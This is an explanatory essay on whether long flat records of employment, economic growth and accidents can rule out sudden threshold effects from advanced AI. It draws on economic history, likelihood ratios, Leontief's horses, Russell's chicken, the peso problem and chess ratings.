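# Can flat historical trends rule out threshold effects from advanced AI?

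## The argument from a flat trend and what it would have to show

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on long statistical records of employment, economic growth and accidents. Many of these records have changed slowly for decades, and some economists, investors and journalists see this as a reason to expect no abrupt change from AI. Others reply that the records would look the same whether or not an abrupt change lay ahead. They point to horses, whose numbers held up through a century of better engines and then collapsed. Both groups are discussing AI well beyond the systems now in wide use, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

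The argument from a flat trend runs as follows:

1. A series, such as the employment rate, has been stable for a long time.
2. It stayed stable while earlier technologies, among them steam power, electricity and computers, spread through the economy.
3. So advanced AI will not move it abruptly.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) argues that new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. Farm employment took generations to shrink after the invention of the tractor, and the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, as industry mechanised. A shorter version of this argument in The Washington Times (2026) is that AI is unlikely to cause lasting unemployment because people overstated that danger each time in the past. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a scholarly survey, accepts the history but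 leaves open whether AI will follow the same pattern.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the past. Step 3 follows only with a further premise, that whatever kept the series steady through steam and electricity will keep working when machines can do most of what people do. Some defenders argue for that premise directly. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that human wants have no fixed limit, so cheaper thinking will create demand for new kinds of work. As Fortune (2026) explains, the essay targets the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so machines that do more of it must leave people with less. The essay's argument about human wants is a claim about how economies work, and it needs support beyond the length of the record.

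### The three series

The unemployment rate is the share of people in the labour force (those who have a job or are looking for one) who are out of work. The employment rate is the share of a whole population, often people aged 25 to 54, with a job. People who lose their jobs and stop looking for work no longer count towards the unemployment rate, but they still lower the employment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put US unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not searched in the previous four weeks or were not available to start work.

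Productivity is output per hour of work, and income growth is usually the yearly change in gross domestic product (GDP) per person. A growth series is "flat" when its rate of growth holds steady. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

Accident rates divide deaths, injuries or failures by a measure of exposure, such as workers employed or miles travelled. Technology has made life safer over the last few centuries, as The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, observes, though technology also brought boiler explosions and factory accidents. For AI, people usually cite a lack of incidents. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay that predates today's language models, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the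 lab".

A flat series is one that keeps changing at about its usual pace, whether that pace is zero, 2 percent a year or a slow decline. A broad series can stay flat even when one of its largest parts almost disappears. Total employment kept growing while the share of American workers in farming fell from roughly a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 percent by 2017, a figure a16z uses to show that displaced farmhands found other work.

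### Four claims that people run together

Writers on AI and jobs move easily between "not yet", "not soon", "never" and "only gradually". Each needs different evidence.

Current figures bear directly on "not yet", which is a claim about the present. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* summarises a Budget Lab at Yale study of the American mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely moved. The researchers say their method might miss a small effect but would certainly detect a very large one. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith draws a similar conclusion from the US employment rate for people of prime working age, which was close to its record high.

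"Not soon" is a forecast over some period, long or short, and it adds an assumption about how quickly AI and its use will grow. The Economist reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.2 million more American jobs in 2034 than in 2024, a rise of 3 percent. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to last one more year. The bank regards the wave of layoffs as delayed, so its economists can hold "not soon" without holding "never".

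The plainest claim that AI will never cause permanent, economy-wide unemployment comes from a16z, which dismisses the idea as bad economics and worse history. Most other writers who are calm about AI and jobs stop short of saying never. The Economist calls mass unemployment from AI unprecedented but grants that it could still happen. Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes a September 2026 article in the magazine as saying that AI may eventually make many people unemployable, but that there was no sign of it so far.

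A change that happens "only gradually" can still be large, as the decline of farm work was. Brookings describes AI's early effects as a gradual evolution because computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces. Theory does not guarantee that pattern. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can combine people and machines, and proves that human employment changes continuously as AI improves if, among other conditions, a certain curve in the model bends downward throughout. Better AI can reverse that bend, and the proof then no longer applies.

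The conclusion of the flat-trend argument is that any effect of AI on the series will be gradual. Supporters often defend this conclusion with evidence that AI has not affected the series yet, and then take comfort as if they had shown that it never will.

### Kinds of change

A threshold effect is a large change in an outcome that begins only once a cause, such as machine ability, passes a certain level. Pre-threshold data are observations from before the cause reached that level.

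A discontinuity is a jump in a series far larger than its past rate of change would suggest. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls ten years or more "substantial" and a hundred or more "large". This measure suits series that grow. If an employment rate has stayed around one level, its past rate of change is close to zero, and almost any movement would equal centuries of change at that rate. For such a series, one has to compare the jump with the usual year-to-year variation.

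A structural break, or regime change, is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, such as a change in its average, its growth rate or its relationship to other series. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) writes it as an equation whose coefficients take one set of values up to a certain date and another afterwards. Economists have long looked for such breaks in productivity. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, for example, Hansen (2001) applied the newer methods to output per worker-hour in American durable-goods manufacturing.

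Discontinuities, structural breaks and threshold effects overlap only in part. A lockdown that doubles unemployment for three months causes a discontinuity, but not a structural break if the old pattern returns. A slowdown in productivity growth from 3 percent to 2 percent can be a structural break without a jump in any single year. The term "threshold effect" describes how a change comes about, and the change may be either a discontinuity or a structural break.

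Some figures also move long before others. A stock is a total at one date, such as people employed or horses alive; a flow is what changes it, such as hires or births. Kaymak (2026) reports in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, that since late 2022 American unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations have been taking longer to find new jobs but have not been leaving their old ones any faster, so an observer who tracked only layoffs would have missed the change.

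### A steady cause and a sudden result

An invented example shows how a threshold effect can arise from smooth progress. An insurance office employs 100 clerks, each of whom checks 10 claims an hour, and the number of claims never changes. The office could instead rent machines, each at the same hourly cost as a clerk. A machine checks 2 claims an hour in year 1, and its speed rises by one claim an hour every year. The office uses whichever is cheaper per claim, but under its employment contracts it can dismiss only half the clerks in the first year after it decides to switch.

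| Year | Machine's speed (claims an hour) | Clerks employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 6 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 50 |
| 11 | 12 | 0 |

The machine improves by the same amount each year, while the number of clerks stays the same for nine years and then falls to zero over the next two. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives the same pattern formally. In its simplest case, the cheapest way to divide a task between people and AI stays the same while the ranking of their costs does, and can jump from one extreme to the other when the ranking flips. The actual switch may come later, because contracts, routines and the cost of reorganising can delay it.

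If the machine had instead stalled for good at 8 claims an hour in year 7, the office would still have had 100 clerks in each of the first nine years. The staffing record therefore couldn't be used to distinguish the two machines, but timing them would show the difference.

The result changes if the clerks differ. Suppose there are ten offices of 100 clerks each, and clerks in the slowest office check 3 claims an hour, those in the next check 4, and so on up to 12. The machine overtakes the slowest office in year 3 and another office every year after that, so from year 3 total staff falls each year by about a tenth of its original size. In this case, nine years of flat staffing would be strong evidence that the machine was not improving as claimed.

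### How much a flat record is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence of this kind. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival, and a ratio of 1 means the data favour neither.

Consider a child who has spent a day with a cousin who has chickenpox. The rash takes at least ten days to appear. On day 3 the child's skin is clear, as it would be with or without the infection, so the ratio is 1 and the parents have learned nothing. By day 18, let us say, nine in ten infected children would have a rash. Clear skin now has a probability of about 1 if the child escaped and 0.1 if not, a ratio of 10 in favour of escape. To update a belief, one multiplies:

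odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Clear skin shifts the odds toward escape by a factor of ten, whatever odds the parents started with. Parents who began at even odds should now think escape ten times as likely as infection, but those who had good reason to start at nine to one for infection should end up close to even.

A long flat employment series is only weak evidence against a threshold effect, because people who expect one seldom claim to know where the threshold lies. If half the versions they find plausible would have moved employment by now, and the other half would not, then the flat record has a probability of about one half under their hypothesis and close to 1 if there is no threshold. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2 against them. They should give up the versions with an early threshold and become somewhat less confident overall, but the record doesn't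 help distinguish a late threshold from no threshold.

Data count against a hypothesis when they are less probable under it than under its rival, and rule it out when they could hardly have occurred had it been true. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies the stricter test to American job figures. Its benchmark is an extreme case in which all the working time that people report saving with AI turns into lower employment. In the paper's re-estimate of the Budget Lab's comparison of occupations, that case corresponds to a response of 0.36, measured roughly as the proportional fall in employment per unit of working time done with AI. The largest response compatible with the data is 0.39. If the paper's assumptions about where people use AI and how employers respond hold, the flat figures exclude larger responses but not the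 extreme case. This is partly because use was low. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed American adults spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI, and workers put the time saved at 1.4 to 2.2 percent of hours. An effect of that size is hard to distinguish from survey noise.

### Where the two sides part

Defenders and critics of the flat-trend argument mostly accept the same historical figures but disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to AI to supply a base rate. Defenders group AI with steam, electricity and computers, which changed what people did for a living without ending demand for human labor. Critics think a machine that can do nearly all human work may displace people as the engine displaced horses. The two camps also interpret the historical record on horses differently.

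The two examples also differ in how much warning they give. Flat totals are informative if the economy is like the ten offices, because a threshold effect would show up first in the most exposed jobs, but not if large parts of it are like the single office. Economic models can produce either case, depending on which tasks machines can take over and how hard it is to run production without the remaining tasks.

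Two further disputes are more empirical. People disagree about how often long trends have broken in the past, which should set the starting estimate of how likely a break is. They also disagree about how many years of data a statistical test needs to confirm a break, since a series can look flat for some time after the process behind it has changed. How much the figures available in late 2026 can show depends largely on whether people have yet used AI heavily enough, and given it enough control, to affect jobs, productivity or accidents.

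## The case for trusting a long stable trend

People who trust long trends often start with American income per person, which has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Over 150 years, that rate multiplies income almost twentyfold. Jones (2025) showed the series in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. His chart uses a ratio scale, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so steady growth appears as a straight line. Incomes dropped below the line in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War.

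The same period brought most of the technologies that people now compare with AI. In an essay quoted by Conversable Economist (2026), Jones writes that Thomas Edison's experiments with electric light were just beginning in the 1870s, and that fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and city life. The internal combustion engine, airplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet followed. Economic historians count many of these as general-purpose technologies, because most of the economy came to use them. Jones concludes that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

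### Why this is more than extrapolation

Growth stayed near 2 percent through several inventions that might well have changed it, which gives defenders of the trend a better argument than simply assuming that the future will resemble the past. A lasting change would have been visible in the chart. If electrification had raised growth from 2 to 3 percent for fifty years, Americans would have ended that period more than 60 percent richer than the trend implies.

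Economic growth continued at about 2 percent a year while computing power became 100 million times cheaper in the half century after 1970. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks on the blog Conversable Economist what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told of that fall in price. Many people would have expected most workers to become obsolete.

Some investors reason the same way. A Reuters column on Zawya reports that strategists at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, looked at the same 150 years in their outlook for 2026. They wrote that steam, electricity and the digital revolution had not lifted the United States out of its 2 percent trend, and they called a breakout "a tall order". They still thought a breakout was conceivable, because AI might speed up innovation itself.

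The line is less informative about shorter periods. Syverson (2026) points out that past general-purpose technologies did accelerate productivity, but that American output per hour grew by only about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. a16z credits electrification with doubling productivity growth for decades. These accounts fit Jones's chart if the accelerations were temporary, or if other parts of the economy slowed at the same time. A decade of 3 percent growth leaves incomes only about 10 percent above the line, which is hard to see on a chart where they rise twentyfold. The record is therefore strong evidence that earlier technologies did not permanently raise the growth rate, but much weaker evidence against surges that lasted ten or fifteen years.

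### What kept growth at 2 percent

Jones thinks each big idea may have kept growth from falling. Ideas get harder to find, and an economy that had only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have run into diminishing returns. On this reading, the chart does not show that new technologies make no difference to growth.

Suppose existing technologies would give 2 percent growth in this decade, 1.5 percent in the next and 1 percent in the one after that. A new technology that adds half a point in the second decade and a full point in the third will hold growth at 2 percent throughout. Anyone who looked only at total growth would conclude that the new technology had no effect. Jones suggests that AI may be the latest such technology, allowing 2 percent growth to continue for another fifty years when it would otherwise have slowed.

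This account relies on a theory that growth comes from new ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so living standards depend on the total number of ideas anyone has ever had. Ideas come from people who look for them, so in the long run, income per person grows at a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers, inventors and entrepreneurs grows. The theory therefore treats 2 percent growth as the result of a growing search for ideas that are increasingly hard to find, rather than as a constant of nature.

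The same theory gives Jones a reason to take an acceleration seriously. If software can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many people are born and trained. Jones describes how AI could automate most coding, then help design better algorithms and computer chips, and then better robots to do physical work. He sees no reason why any of these steps must fail, though any of them might. He had given an OpenAI model a problem in growth theory that had taken him a couple of hours at a whiteboard, and it produced the right answer in five minutes, although it made mistakes on other occasions.

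Jones admits that a career spent on the 2 percent chart should bias him towards expecting more of the same. He is nevertheless persuaded that "this could be different", over the next 25 years rather than the next five, and describes unchanged growth as the worst case. In slides from February 2026, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, though he also expects weak links, the tasks that production cannot do without, to slow the change. His chart supports the flat-trend argument, and he accepts the history it shows, but he does not assume that the trend will continue. His explanation of the trend does not require the next technology to be just large enough to offset the slowdown in the others.

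### Two centuries of warnings about jobs

The case about employment has an advantage over the one about growth, because people published forecasts that machines would destroy work, and these can be checked. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) surveys these warnings from the eighteenth century onwards. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wrote that he never wished to see machines such as sawmills, which would put thousands of people out of useful work. The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited everyone, but by 1821 he had concluded that it could make part of the population redundant. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected industry to go on displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them. Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* (1995) approvingly cited a union leader's forecast that in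 thirty years only 2 percent of existing workers might be enough to produce everything people demanded. Thirty years later, in 2025, American unemployment was between 4 and 5 percent.

Mokyr and his co-authors also explain why the pessimists were wrong. Early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they increased the demand for mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the new factories and accountants to keep the books. Inventors also created new products, which led to new industries. The children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. Forecasters could list the jobs a machine threatened but not the jobs nobody had thought of yet, so they tended to overestimate net job losses.

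Farming is the clearest example. Some of the worry in Clague's time was about the tractor, and farm work did shrink almost to nothing as a share of American jobs. Meanwhile, as a16z notes, farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. The pessimists of the 1930s correctly predicted that machines would displace farm workers, but they didn't expect the rest of the economy to absorb them.

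The Industrial Revolution was hard on many of the people who lived through it. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers' trade quite quickly after 1815. Mokyr and colleagues write that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity.

Employment figures also leave out how long people work. In the rich Western economies, workers averaged about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. The employment rate can therefore hold steady while the average worker's hours fall by half. The trend in hours also misled people who trusted it. The American manufacturing week fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that pace it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes imagined a future working week of fifteen hours, but most full-time employees still work far longer.

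### Leontief's horses

The best-known of the later warnings came from Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics. In 1966 he compared workers with horses, which were still indispensable in 1910 after decades of rapid technological progress but had almost disappeared from farms and transport by 1960. He raised the danger again in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, a 1982 *Scientific American* article. American unemployment had just passed 10 percent and seemed to be rising from one business cycle to the next.

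Unemployment peaked in 1982, fell during the rest of the decade, and has since stayed below that peak except for a few months at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Median pay after inflation did not fall as Leontief had feared, although it has grown little since 1979. Many economists came to see the horse comparison as one more failed prediction.

However, Leontief's reading of the 1982 figures is a separate claim from the comparison with horses. His reading was wrong, arguably because he trusted a decade of rising unemployment over a much longer record without a lasting rise. The comparison with horses concerns what happens when a machine can replace a worker in nearly every task. No machine of the 1980s came close to that, so low unemployment in the following decades did not test the comparison.

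### A search for early signs

Most of this evidence consists of individual forecasts and their outcomes. Scholl and Hanson (2019) took a more systematic approach in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. Politicians and journalists were then predicting a wave of automation. In October 2019, the moderator of a Democratic presidential debate cited a study's projection that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years. Hanson explained in *Automation* that past data could help check such claims because most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, and an automation revolution should therefore already have left traces.

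The two researchers used 1,505 expert reports on how automated particular jobs were, covering 832 American job types between 1999 and 2019, to find what predicted the level of automation. They tested predictors including pay, employment, two published measures of how vulnerable a job is to automation, and 251 job features from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. The 25 best job features accounted for about 55 percent, and once these were included, the other measures added little. The features were ordinary. Hanson, in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, mentions work at a pace set by equipment and the importance of repeating the same tasks.

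In a 2020 study published in *Economics Letters*, the best predictors of automation stayed the same over the twenty years studied, which suggests that the kind of work open to automation had not changed. Jobs had instead gradually become more suitable for it. Where automation increased, neither pay nor employment changed in any predictable direction.

This is good evidence that no automation revolution was under way before 2020. Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers have little to fear even if one does come. That conclusion extends a result about small increases in familiar kinds of automation to a much larger change, which would be reasonable if a revolution consisted of many more such increases. But the data end three years before ChatGPT appeared and include no job in which a machine took over nearly everything the worker did.

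### The argument from precedent in 2026

a16z makes the most forceful recent case from history. The firm's essay argues that theory and precedent both favour the optimists, and that anyone who expects a different outcome from AI needs more than "frantic handwaving". In other words, precedent puts the burden of proof on the pessimists.

Some of its examples involve office work, which makes them closer to AI than the tractor is. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000. Those who left found other work, since the share of Americans with jobs, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as it was then. The remaining workers did rather well, with average weekly pay at travel agencies rising from 87 percent of the overall average in 2000 to 99 percent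 in 2025.

The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It invests in technology companies, including AI companies, which would benefit if customers, workers and legislators came to believe that AI poses no threat to employment. This is a reason to ask how a16z chose its examples, though it does not make them false, and other people can check the figures. In each example, machines took over part of an occupation and left work that people could still do better or more cheaply, either in the same trade or elsewhere.

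Besides citing precedent, the essay argues that although demand for a particular product can run out, since few households want a third car, the idea of a limit to the demand for thinking is absurd. That may well be right, but people may not be the ones who do the thinking. Demand for horses collapsed even though demand for transport kept growing.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect gradual change. They distinguish what AI can do from what organisations do with it. Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review new work, illustrates their three stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool on a large scale is diffusion. Diffusion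 depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

Slow adoption can make a sudden jump in AI ability show up in statistics as a gradual change. Suppose a system that could do 30 percent of all office work appears overnight. If organisations take twenty years to hand that work over at an even pace, the share that AI does rises by only 1.5 percentage points a year. In *at a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor sum up the argument of one from May 2025 as the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

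Electricity took decades to spread through American manufacturing. Around 1900 only 5 percent of factories used it to power their machines, and by 1930 it supplied almost 80 percent of manufacturing power. Factory owners had to replace shafts and belts with individual motors and reorganise the work around them. Jones likewise argues that a new technology takes decades to raise GDP, because people must first redesign factories and organisations to make use of it.

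In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. He spent the second part of the talk explaining why he is not very worried about that possibility. An essay he and Kapoor published the following month argued, on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

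A framework that holds only if there is no discontinuity cannot rule one out. A smooth trend also depends on organisations adopting AI at different times. If most of them wait for the same drop in cost or the same gain in reliability, they may switch within a few years of each other.

### Whether earlier technologies resemble AI

Critics of the flat-trend argument say that a trend that held through electricity and computers may not hold through advanced AI, just as a bridge that has carried ten-tonne trucks for a century may not bear fifty tonnes. The earlier technologies test the trend only if they resemble AI in the respect that matters. For employment, that is whether the machines leave enough work that people can do at a competitive cost.

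Mokyr and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not reason, compare, compute or read. If AI and robotics continue to advance, they write, it is "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". They still consider permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, partly because of comparative advantage: people can specialise in whatever they do least badly relative to machines. The economist Brad DeLong is less reassured in his reply to their article, *Technological Progress Anxiety*, published by Equitable Growth. When machines took over the work of backs and hands, he argues, people moved on to work that needed a brain. Now that machines are starting to replace brains as well, he thinks much less remains for people to move on to.

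Defenders can answer that machines have been taking over mental work for decades. Computers did calculation, filing and search well before today's AI, and better instruments and software have automated parts of scientific research. Defenders can also cite a failed forecast about AI itself. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating some of a worker's tasks can make the rest more valuable.

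Jones expects wages to fall where AI takes over all the tasks in a job, such as driving for Uber. The historical record therefore supports defenders of the trend as long as AI does only part of most jobs, however large that part becomes. Many occupations have disappeared and their workers have found others, but machines have never been able to do nearly everything in every occupation at once. Some work would survive even then, because people value watching or dealing with other people. Chess, for example, is more popular than ever, even though a phone can beat the world's best player. We can't tell from two centuries of mechanisation whether that kind of demand could employ most of the population.

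The growth record has the same limitation. Earlier inventions helped researchers without replacing them, so the 2 percent trend comes from a period when research could expand only as fast as the number of researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires only that AI spread at about the pace of earlier technologies, whatever it can do. So far the comparison looks reasonable, since employed Americans still spent no more than about 6 percent of their working hours using generative AI in mid-2026. But people had to do all the work of adopting electricity themselves, from rewiring factories to retraining staff. AI systems that could do much of the work of adopting AI would remove one of the main reasons earlier technologies took decades to spread.

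## The case that data from before a threshold do not bear on it

Some critics of the flat-trend argument hold that a record from before a threshold, however long, has no bearing on whether the threshold exists. This goes further than saying that AI differs from electricity.

Suppose one person believes that employment will fall sharply once machines can do nine-tenths of office work more cheaply than clerks, and another believes that it never will. While machines can do only a fifth of that work, both people expect employment to stay where it is. A flat record from that period is equally likely on either view, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a hundred years of such data would give neither person a reason to change their mind.

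This argument works only if the two people expect the same record. Someone who thinks employment will fall in step with machine ability expects a decline already, so a flat record counts against that view.

### Russell's chicken

This difficulty is a case of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gives the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. He comments that the chicken would have benefited from a more refined view of how regular nature is.

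Someone who keeps chickens as pets and someone who keeps them for meat both feed them every morning, so being fed for two hundred mornings doesn't help a chicken tell which kind of owner it has. If the owner who keeps them for meat fattens them with larger meals, a large meal is even slight evidence that the chicken will be killed. The chicken would learn more from what had happened to the older chickens in the yard.

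Russell applies the same reasoning to the sunrise, asking whether people have any good reason beyond habit to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Most people would point to what astronomers know about the Earth's rotation. The chicken has no such reason for its expectation, and it would have been worried if it had understood why farmers keep poultry. The story is a good argument against relying on a record alone, but it does not show that long regularities usually end badly, and most of them, like the sunrise, continue.

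### The peso problem

Economists met a similar difficulty with the Mexican peso. By the mid-1970s Mexico had fixed the peso to the dollar for more than twenty years, yet Mexican banks paid much higher interest than American ones. Investors could apparently earn the difference without risk by converting dollars to pesos and later back. Milton Friedman, who is usually credited with the term "peso problem", thought the gap reflected a fear of devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46 percent.

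If depositors had seen a one in ten chance each year of a fall that size, they would have wanted nearly 5 percentage points of extra interest to make up for it. At those odds, about a third of ten-year periods would pass without a devaluation. An economist who studied one of those periods would find that depositors had collected the extra interest every year and lost nothing, and might conclude that their fears were irrational even if they had judged the risk correctly.

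Lewis (1991) explains that when a change people expect takes a long time to arrive, their forecasts look systematically wrong in a small sample. Lewis looked for this effect in American interest rates from 1979 to 1982. In *"Peso Problem" Explanations for Term Structure Anomalies*, Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (1997) note that economists often reserve the term "peso problem" for a rare catastrophe that happens to be missing from the data. They define it more broadly, as any sample in which events occurred much more or less often than people had reason to expect.

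Unlike the chicken, an observer of the peso had a second series, the interest gap, which showed signs of trouble when the exchange rate did not. The gap measured depositors' fears, which could have been mistaken, but it was still better evidence about a devaluation than another year at the same exchange rate.

### "Horses"

The best-known recent version of the argument is *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 by Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic (not the economist Jones who drew the 2 percent growth chart). *Horses* argues that engines improved steadily, by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, or nearly fortyfold in total, but became equivalent to horses suddenly. American horses were unaffected for a long time and then almost disappeared within a generation.

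He then describes part of his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were bringing him 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by his estimate, a thousandth of the cost.

The total number of answers grew almost eightfold, while the number that people gave fell by four-fifths. Demand for answers grew, as a16z would expect, but the machine met nearly all of it.

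The example covers one task at one AI company, and Andy Jones mentions that answering questions was only part of the job. But it does show the limits of a flat series, since nobody could have told from the number of questions staff answered in early 2024 whether Claude would soon be good enough or never would be. Regular tests of Claude's answers might have given some warning.

### Checking the chess example

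The talk also uses the example of chess, where computers improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years, according to Andy Jones. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent.

Elo ratings measure chess skill, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result when they meet. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

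expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 382 points, and a score of 10 percent means trailing by the same amount. Going from one to the other therefore takes about 764 points, or some 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years the computer would gain only 500 points, enough to take the grandmaster from 81 percent to 19 percent.

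Draws make the discrepancy larger. A grandmaster who wins 90 percent of games and draws the rest scores 95 percent, and the fall from 95 to 5 percent takes about 20 years.

The dates can be checked too. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post that uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, puts the best program of 1984 at 1,631 points. The table below adds 50 points a year to that figure and applies the formula to a grandmaster rated 2,800, a level very few players have ever reached.

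| Year | Program's rating | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,631 | 99.9% |
| 1990 | 1,931 | 99% |
| 1995 | 2,181 | 97% |
| 2000 | 2,431 | 89% |
| 2005 | 2,681 | 66% |
| 2010 | 2,931 | 32% |
| 2015 | 3,181 | 10% |
| 2020 | 3,431 | 3% |

The talk's claim about 2000 is about right, but on this straight line the grandmaster's score does not fall to 10 percent until 2015. These dates are approximate. Ratings from computer tournaments and human tournaments are not strictly comparable, and according to the post, a program had passed human level by 2005, a little ahead of the line.

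The main point still holds after the correction. Between 1984 and 1995, the program in the table gains 550 points, and the grandmaster's score drops by less than 3 percentage points. Over the next twenty-five years, the same rate of progress lowers that score from 97 percent to 3 percent. *Step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on the talk, points out that results against a fixed opponent follow an S-curve, and that it is a mistake to use the flat part to judge how much time remains.

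The evidence also supports the claim that progress was steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

Computers overtook humans at chess suddenly only from the point of view of a single player. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to almost 2,900 for the best player in history, and computers took about 49 years to cross that range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The blogger Scott Alexander had believed that machines would pass from the worst human level to the best very quickly, but this evidence, gathered by the researcher Katja Grace, persuaded him otherwise, as he describes in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*. A chart of the share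 of human players the best program could beat would have risen for decades, much as staff numbers fell year after year in the example of the ten insurance offices.

People could have forecast the change before grandmasters started losing. In 1995, when the grandmaster in the table was still scoring 97 percent, anyone who extended the trend in computer ratings would have predicted an even match in about 2007.

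### How much five quiet years should change a forecast

For anyone who is unsure when a threshold will come, the likelihood ratio is not exactly 1. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to a threshold in the next 20 years, spread evenly at 3 percentage points a year, and a 40 percent chance to no threshold ever. Five flat years eliminate 15 points, which leaves 45 for a threshold in the remaining years and 40 for never. The chance of a threshold is now 45 out of 85, or about 53 percent.

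| Flat years so far | Chance of a threshold before year 20 ends | Chance of one in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 53% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 43% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 27% | 5.5% |
| 19 | 7% | 7.0% |

As years pass without a threshold, one becomes less likely overall, but the risk in the coming year rises because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years.

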